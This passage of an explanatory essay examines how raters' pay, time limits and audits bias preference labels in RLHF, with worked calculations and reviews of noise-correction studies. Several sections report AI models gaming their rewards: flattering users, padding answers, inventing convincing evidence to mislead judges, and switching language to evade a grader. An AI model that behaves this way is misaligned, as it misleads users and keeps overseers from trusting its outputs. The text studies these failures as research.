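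One interviewee's team was marking sexist stereotypes in court transcripts. The researchers couldn't agree on whether to count an interrupted exchange once or three times, so they labelled longer passages, which improved agreement. But they could no longer count how often a lawyer had repeated a claim, and repetition affects a jury.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to claiming that raters predict the reviewer's judgement. It reviews 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and describes "performative alignment", in which workers in poorer countries who fear losing pay set aside their own cultural judgement and guess what the requester wants. It also argues that measures such as kappa encourage companies to remove raters who disagree, so that the remaining agreement looks like quality.

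This is a stronger claim than raters' own accounts support so far. Munir and colleagues cite three papers for the guessing but don't estimate how many labels it changes. They are also more inclined than most researchers to see disagreement as a sign of real differences between people. That is a reasonable starting point when raters judge whether a joke about religion is offensive, but much less so when one rater has run a piece of code and the other hasn't.

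### What agreement measures are good for

Agreement rates are a good way to catch raters who guess. Over 100 shared pairs, chance would typically move a rater's agreement by about four or five points, so a guesser's 50% would stand out from a careful rater's 82%. Like reviewer audits, this comparison works less well on close calls.

Low agreement can also show that the instructions are bad. Harvey and colleagues separate five reasons why a label may be wrong:

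- **Error:** the rater didn't follow the instructions.
- **Ambiguity:** the instructions don't settle the question.
- **Impossibility:** the item doesn't contain enough information.
- **Subjectivity:** the answer depends on the rater's values.
- **Identity:** the wrong kind of rater did the work, such as a chatbot answering for a person.

Retraining or removing a rater helps with only some causes of disagreement. When many raters disagree about the same items, the task is more likely to be ambiguous or impossible. According to a 2025 study by Zhang and others, cited by Harvey and colleagues, managers often treat all such disagreement as error and refuse to pay large numbers of workers. The next group of workers then faces the same unclear instructions.

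Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI discussed their disagreements before they wrote their instructions. They agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, compared with about 65% on the most difficult ones. Some of that gain probably came from a clearer shared standard, and some may have come from one person persuading another. They also kept including comparisons between a model's summary and a human one to see whether raters' preferences drifted over time, and found little change.

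Agreement between raters is also a poor substitute for checking whether each rater is consistent. Liu and colleagues recommend showing raters the same pair again, a check survey researchers call test-retest reliability. Harvey and colleagues interviewed one person who wondered whether anyone had ever done this, and they cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported test-retest reliability.

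### What buyers don't know

Developers could help outsiders judge these figures by publishing more details, such as raters' pay, the time allowed per task, agreement before any filtering and the share of data discarded. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Klie, Castilho and Gurevych, which found that many papers don't describe at all how their labels were collected.

In some cases, developers may not know how vendors manage their raters. Ziegler and colleagues mention that Scale gave its raters quality-control questions and threw away the work of weak raters, but that customers didn't see these details. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia, which paid for the labels, noticed that Scale's raters gave stronger verdicts than Translated's, who more often called one answer only slightly better. They suggest that Scale may have trained its raters to be decisive, "explicitly or implicitly", or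 that the questions in other languages may have been easier.

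## What rater errors do to the trained model

Developers train models on many thousands of labels, so they don't need every label to be right. It matters more whether the mistakes that a piece rate or an audit causes are random or lean in one direction.

### Guessing compared with predicting the reviewer

If careful raters choose a plain, correct answer over a polished, wrong one 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the correct answer a lead of 1.39 points, the natural logarithm of 0.8 / 0.2.

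- If raters flip a coin on half of these pairs, the correct answer gets 65% of the labels (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5). Its lead shrinks to 0.62 points.
- If raters predict a reviewer who picks the polished answer 70% of the time, the correct answer gets 30% of the labels. It now trails by 0.85 points.

The table shows how often a majority of labels would favour the correct answer if several raters judged the same pair.

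| Labels per pair | Raters guess half the time | Raters predict the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 30% |
| 3 | 72% | 22% |
| 9 | 83% | 10% |

Extra labels gradually reduce the error caused by guessing, but when raters predict the reviewer's judgement, extra labels only make the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking. The margin of error on the 0.85-point deficit falls from about 0.43 points with 100 labels to about 0.04 with 10,000.

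Most teams probably include careful raters, raters who guess, and raters who predict what the reviewer would choose. Guesses split evenly between the answers, so they don't affect which one comes out ahead. In this example, the polished answer wins once predicted labels outnumber careful ones by more than three to two. That takes just over 60% of the labels if nobody guesses, but just over 30% if half the labels are guesses. Guessing harms the ranking mainly by leaving fewer careful labels to outweigh the systematic errors.

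### What harder training does to a bias

When the developer then trains the AI model on the reward model's scores, a penalty keeps it close to the starting model. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give the ideal result of this training:

new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × exp(score / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means harder training. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the plain correct answer and the polished wrong one. After ideal training, it gives the correct answer this often:

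| Labels | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters | 80% | 94% | 99.6% |
| Raters guess half the time | 65% | 78% | 92% |
| Raters predict the reviewer | 30% | 16% | 3% |

At β = 1, the trained model reproduces the proportions in the labels. Lowering β trains the model harder, which corrects for most of the guessing but nearly eliminates the correct answer when raters have chosen what they expected the reviewer to choose. Developers can't rely on lowering β alone to deal with guessing, because every reward model has other flaws that the trained model also exploits under harder training.

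### Guessing only on the hard tasks

Raters who have little time per task are more likely to guess on long, difficult tasks than on easy ones. This can produce a systematic error in the reward model even if no rater is biased.

Suppose that in 80% of pairs the longer answer is correct, and raters choose it 90% of the time. In the other 20%, the shorter answer is correct, but checking this takes 15 minutes, so raters guess. Suppose also that the reward model gives an answer some points for being correct and some for being longer.

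1. In the easy pairs, the better answer is both correct and longer. To predict a 90% win rate, the two awards must add up to 2.2 points.
2. In the hard pairs, one answer is correct and the other is longer, and each wins half the time. The two awards must therefore be equal.
3. Each award is 1.1 points.

The reward model gives length as much weight as correctness, even though no rater preferred length for its own sake. If the raters had also been right 90% of the time on the hard pairs, the reward model would have given all 2.2 points to correctness and none to length. An AI model trained on the flawed scores can raise its score as much by padding an answer as by getting the facts right, and padding is easier.

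This example assumes that the reward model can recognise a correct answer. If it can't, it will probably rely on length even more.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) says that errors in preference data are typically uneven, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. It adds that most methods for handling bad labels assume the same error rate throughout a class of labels.

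### Experiments with random errors

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) at Google tested the effect of random errors by adding them deliberately. They used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation. They treated a large reward model as the true judge of quality and had it label pairs of answers from a smaller language model. They then corrupted some of the labels, trained the smaller model on the labelled pairs with DPO, and measured its win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

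When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising that share by ten percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the original model with 45% of labels wrong, and did worse only when the labels were random.

A coin flip is right half the time, so raters who guess on 60% of tasks get about 30% of labels wrong. By this measure, further guessing would seriously harm the trained model only once raters were guessing on about 80% of tasks.

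Gao, Alon and Metzler cite research in which 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences differed from those of experts. Some of those differences are legitimate matters of taste. Labels of this quality would still be usable if the remaining differences were all random, so it is important to know whether those differences are random.

Gao, Alon and Metzler tested three types of error: flipping labels at random, making mistakes more likely when the two answers were close in quality, and adding random amounts to each answer's score before comparing them. They found that all three did similar harm and concluded that the rate of errors matters rather than the type. But none of the three favoured one kind of answer, so the experiment can't show what happens when errors do. Raters who always miss the mistake in a polished answer could have the same 25% error rate as raters who err at random, but the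 model would learn the same wrong lesson about polished answers every time.

The study used a judge built from human preference labels, so any bias in those labels became part of the standard for success. If the original raters had overrated long summaries, a trained model that wrote longer ones would have scored well.

More recent results for reward models look similar. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model picked the better answer on 80.4% of test pairs when a quarter of its training labels were random, 75.7% when half were, and 72.2% when three-quarters were. With entirely random labels it scored 53.2%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy fell more on the harder chat questions, from 68% with a quarter of labels random to 55% with three-quarters.

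*Beyond Binary Preferences* also reports that "systematic shift" in the labels made little difference. It uses the term for calibration errors, so the finding doesn't cover raters who favour long answers.

### Correcting for random errors

Developers can correct for random errors if they know roughly how common they are. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that each label has the same chance ε of having been flipped, and adjust the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. If L is the loss for a label as recorded and L′ the loss for the same label reversed, the corrected loss is

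[(1 − ε) × L − ε × L′] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the loss that the true label would have given. In effect, the method works backwards from the observed win rate to the original one:

true rate = (observed rate − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

When raters guess half the time, they flip a quarter of the labels, so the correction turns the observed 65% back into 80%. Applying the same correction to raters who predict the reviewer's judgement would turn 30% into 10%, making the mistake worse.

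To test the method, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 preference pairs and flipped 40% of the labels. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews. Ordinary DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with flipped ones, while the corrected version scored 0.99 with flipped labels. When they trained a separate reward model first, the flipped labels lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.78, and the correction raised it to 0.94.

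The error rate in real conversations was unknown, so the researchers tried four values and got the best result with 10%. With that setting, the correction improved a Llama 2 model's win rate over its starting version by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO, as judged by GPT-4.

Correcting for rater errors doesn't restore the information lost to guessing. By one theoretical estimate, if a fraction ε of labels is flipped, a developer needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to do as well as with clean ones. That is four times as many when a quarter of labels are flipped, 25 times at 40%, and 100 times at 45%.

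These figures also show that it matters which tasks raters guess on. Suppose long tasks make up a fifth of a project, and raters guess on 90% of them but never on the others. Only 9% of all labels are then flipped, and if those errors were spread evenly, 1.5 times as many labels would make up for them. But 45% of the labels on long tasks are flipped, so a project made up only of long tasks would need 100 times as many labels. A developer who saw only the overall error rate would not know this.

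### The summariser that learned to copy

The clearest case of a model inheriting a preference shared by its raters comes from OpenAI's early summarisation work, where raters strongly preferred summaries that copied whole sentences. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al.) reports that a model trained on 60,000 of the raters' labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarising news articles.

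Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. But they also preferred copies of the text's first three sentences, made by a simple program, to the human-written summaries 97% and 89% of the time. On Reddit posts, they chose the copied sentences over the trained model's summaries in 55% of comparisons.

Copying was not entirely bad. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each type, they found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with six of each before this training. They offer two explanations:

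- The starting model sometimes copied, and its copied summaries were accurate. Raters rewarded the accuracy, and copying came with it.
- Raters may have saved time by checking mainly for copying, which would explain why they preferred copied text even to good human summaries.

Only the second explanation supports the claim that pressure for speed harms judgement, and nobody timed the raters or asked them how they decided. The study is strong evidence that a model picks up a preference most raters share, but weak evidence that the raters' pay caused that preference.

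Poor labels were harder to catch in time because raters judged answers from the latest version of the model, and their labels went straight back into its training. By the time the quality checks identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that rater's labels. The researchers later planned to collect labels in batches instead.

In one of Ziegler and colleagues' training runs, a coding mistake flipped the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to produce what raters liked least. The same mistake flipped the penalty for unnatural text, so the output stayed fluent. The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model learned to write only such text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only when it had finished. A reward model that ranks some answers the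 wrong way round can likewise train a model to write fluent but consistently bad text.

### Longer and more flattering answers

Models have also learned to write long answers and to flatter people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Singhal and others that trained a reward model on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. A language model trained on its scores wrote longer answers of lower quality.

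The main evidence on flattery is an analysis by Sharma and others of preference data that Anthropic had published. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to satisfy a preference model sometimes made it less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, reports that the model encouraged a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. Neither source traces the update's behaviour to paid raters.

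The main result of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, as summarised by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, is roughly that a model becomes more agreeable during training if its agreeable answers score higher on average than its other answers. In the ideal formula above, a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. If raters prefer the agreeable answer in 55% of pairs where the other answer corrects the user, the agreeable answer scores 0.2 points higher. With β at 0.1, a model that began by agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 88% of the time.

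People on Stack Exchange vote for free, and no reviewer checks their votes. The preference for long answers therefore exists without pay per task or audits, and the preference for agreement may too. Companies that pay raters could strengthen these preferences by giving raters less time to check answers, or weaken them if careful reviewers mark down flattery. These studies can't show which happens more often.

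Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stress or strain from working conditions might also shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. If so, collecting more labels won't remove the shift, and agreement between raters will look normal. If raters' errors are also correlated, each extra label adds less information. For example, if any two raters' errors on the same pair have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand labels give about as much information as ten independent ones. They haven't tested this hypothesis, and much of the public evidence on strain comes from people who review harmful content.

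### Training models to persuade the judge

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They used two tasks, questions about a long passage and programming problems, and trained models on three sources of reward:

- **Untimed judgements:** for the passage questions, a reward model that learned from people who had judged answers without a time limit.
- **Public votes:** for the same questions, a reward model that learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers.
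- **Simple tests:** for programming, a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each program. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

The 45 people recruited to judge the answers had three minutes for a passage question and ten for a program. Reading a typical passage in full would take about 15 minutes. Judges earned more for correct judgements, $3 instead of $1.50 on the passage questions.

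The trained models got hardly any more answers right than the originals, but the judges approved their answers more often. The table gives the share of wrong answers that judges accepted as right.

| Source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Untimed judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues report that the trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. Comparison models that they trained on a reward for being correct misled the judges far less often.

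The study applied time limits only to the people who judged the finished models, and none of the reward models learned from those judgements. It therefore did not test what happens when a model is trained on hurried ratings. The programming reward most resembles a rater's shortcut, because the model earns it by passing a quick check.

The results are also in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and attributed much of the evidence to major bugs, which they say made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim, so the figures in the table are not safe to rely on. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead its raters.

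### When experts write the rubric

Some developers now ask experts to write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, instead of choosing between two answers. A language model then scores thousands of answers against the rubric, and the scores serve as rewards in training. The expert writes the rubric once and may never see the answers.

Rubrics avoid some of the problems with preference labels. People can agree more easily on whether an answer cites a repealed tax rule than on which of two answers is better, and a reviewer can question a criterion directly. But the pay of the expert who writes the rubric and the reviewer's checks affect which criteria go into it.

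For example, suppose a rubric for the tax question gives four points for citing the current rule, three for clear structure and three for covering all the user's concerns. A polished answer that cites the old rule could score six, while a plain answer that cites the current rule might score only five, with four points for accuracy and one for structure. An automated grader that applied this rubric perfectly would still score the wrong answer higher.

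An expert paid per task has a reason to write general criteria such as "clear structure", which fit any question and take seconds. A reviewer who doesn't know tax law can easily approve those criteria but may question one about a recent change in the rules. An expert who learns this will keep the general criteria and leave out the unusual ones. Preference labelling creates the same incentives, but a bad criterion matters more than a bad label because it affects every answer to that prompt instead of a single comparison. With only one rubric per prompt, no other expert's work cancels out the mistake.

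An expert in a hurry might also ask a chatbot for a draft. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated grading, describes experiments in which researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones taken from the model's own mistakes. Replacing 10% of the answers lowered accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8.

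The graders also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites results in which training with automated judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the model, while training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left it worse than before. Models also learn to work around a grader's faults. When one checker rejected English answers, the model answered in Chinese.

Companies presumably measure an automated grader's accuracy by comparing its marks with those of human raters. If the raters give the marks they expect their reviewer to give, the company will choose the grader that best imitates the reviewer, and its accuracy score will measure agreement with the reviewer rather than correctness.

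None of these results concerns experts' pay, and most come from mathematics and programming, where an answer key exists. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that real errors are often systematic rather than random, even in those fields. Rubrics for advice or writing have no answer key, so their errors are harder to find.

### The missing experiment

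The training experiments above begin with labels that already contain errors, or add errors on purpose. None of them changed raters' pay or audits and then trained a model on the resulting labels. Liu and colleagues, whose review of earlier research covers both label errors and contracts for raters, don't mention an experiment that did. A company may have run one privately, but in the published evidence covered here, the link from pay to the trained model is an inference from two separate findings. Pay can change how carefully people work, and a model can learn the errors that raters share.

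A direct test could extend the randomised comparison of hourly pay and a piece rate described earlier. It might work like this:

1. Assign raters at random to four groups, which combine hourly pay or a piece rate with a reviewer who usually checks the facts or one who usually skims.
2. Have every group label the same 10,000 pairs over several months.
3. Train a separate reward model on each group's labels, starting from the same model, and repeat the training several times. Ziegler and colleagues thought that chance differences between training runs were their largest source of variation, and they couldn't estimate it.
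4. Test the reward models on pairs that experts have judged without a time limit. About 1,500 of these should be pairs in which the surface cue and the facts conflict, which is enough to detect a difference between 60% and 65% accuracy fairly reliably.
5. Train an AI model with each reward model, and have different experts compare the results without knowing which group they came from.

At $5 a pair, the raters' pay would come to $200,000, before the cost of the experts and computing.

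The researchers should also train reward models on 2,500 and 5,000 of the labels. If a piece rate only makes raters guess, the reward models trained on the piece-rate groups' labels should catch up with the others as the number of labels grows. If raters have learned to predict a reviewer who skims, the reward models should get better at predicting that reviewer but not at identifying the right answer.

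Outsiders can't easily measure the effects of pay and working conditions with existing data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets usually leave out time on task, breaks and workload, and don't always identify the raters. Developers and their vendors may have much of this information, but raters' pay often depends on the project and the country, so simply comparing existing groups would mix the effect of pay with other differences.

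### Repairing the data afterwards

Developers can also try to correct for rater errors after collecting the labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler tested discarding labels for which a reward model had low confidence. Discarding every label below 80% confidence removed over half the data but still improved the trained model when errors were more common on close pairs. It didn't help when errors were completely random, because they were just as common among the remaining pairs.

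In that experiment, the same judge defined the right answers and flagged doubtful labels. A real company would have to use a reward model trained on its raters' labels. If those raters had chosen the polished wrong answer 70% of the time, the model would be 70% confident in it, and a filter set at 60% would discard every label that favoured the correct answer. This would remove the careful raters' work and leave only labels that favoured the wrong answer.

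**Modelling each rater.** The developer can estimate how careful each rater is, and how much they favour a cue such as length, while it estimates the scores of the answers. For rater j, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[kⱼ × (r₁ − r₂) + bⱼ × d]))

Here kⱼ is the rater's care, which is zero for someone who always guesses, d is the difference in length between the answers, and bⱼ is the rater's preference for length. If one rater in ten strongly favours long answers, the model can detect the preference by comparing that rater with the others, and remove its effect.

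A model that estimates each rater's bias can't detect a preference that all raters share, because it can estimate only how raters differ from one another. If every rater gives longer answers an extra point, the labels look the same as they would if longer answers really were one point better. A developer could detect a shared preference by collecting expert labels on a sample of pairs, or by assigning raters to reviewers at random and comparing the groups. If the raters under one reviewer favour long answers more than the raters under another, the reviewer is the likely cause.

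*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) is sceptical of adding parameters like these. It argues that raters are inconsistent for different reasons, such as having no settled view on a question, and that each reason needs its own treatment.

If the company sends the tax question to three ordinary raters, each with a 29% chance of choosing the short answer, a majority vote chooses it only 20% of the time. Keeping all three labels preserves the minority's view. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that Gordon and others developed a method called jury learning to retain dissenting views, and that Davani and others found that models representing individual raters can do better than majority voting on subjective tasks.

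This remedy works best for questions of taste, where each view deserves some weight. On the tax question, the minority is right, so the developer also needs to know which raters understand tax. The remedy also can't preserve disagreement that raters hide to match the reviewer, so it depends on audits that don't punish honest dissent.

A developer could give more weight to labels that took longer. In the earlier worked example, raters who follow the cue take 5 minutes and those who check the facts take 15. If each group supplies half the labels on pairs where the cue is misleading, the correct answer gets 50% of the votes, or 75% when each label is weighted by the minutes spent on it. If careful raters supply only a fifth of the labels, weighting by time raises the correct answer's share from 20% to 43%, still less than a majority.

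None of the studies above tests this method, and time is an unreliable measure of care. An expert may spot the repealed rule in a minute, and a distracted rater may leave the task open over lunch. Raters who found out about the weighting could let the timer run. Where a strict time allowance makes everyone submit after five minutes, the times will hardly differ. The method is likely to be most useful for labels made before raters had any reason to think about how long they took.
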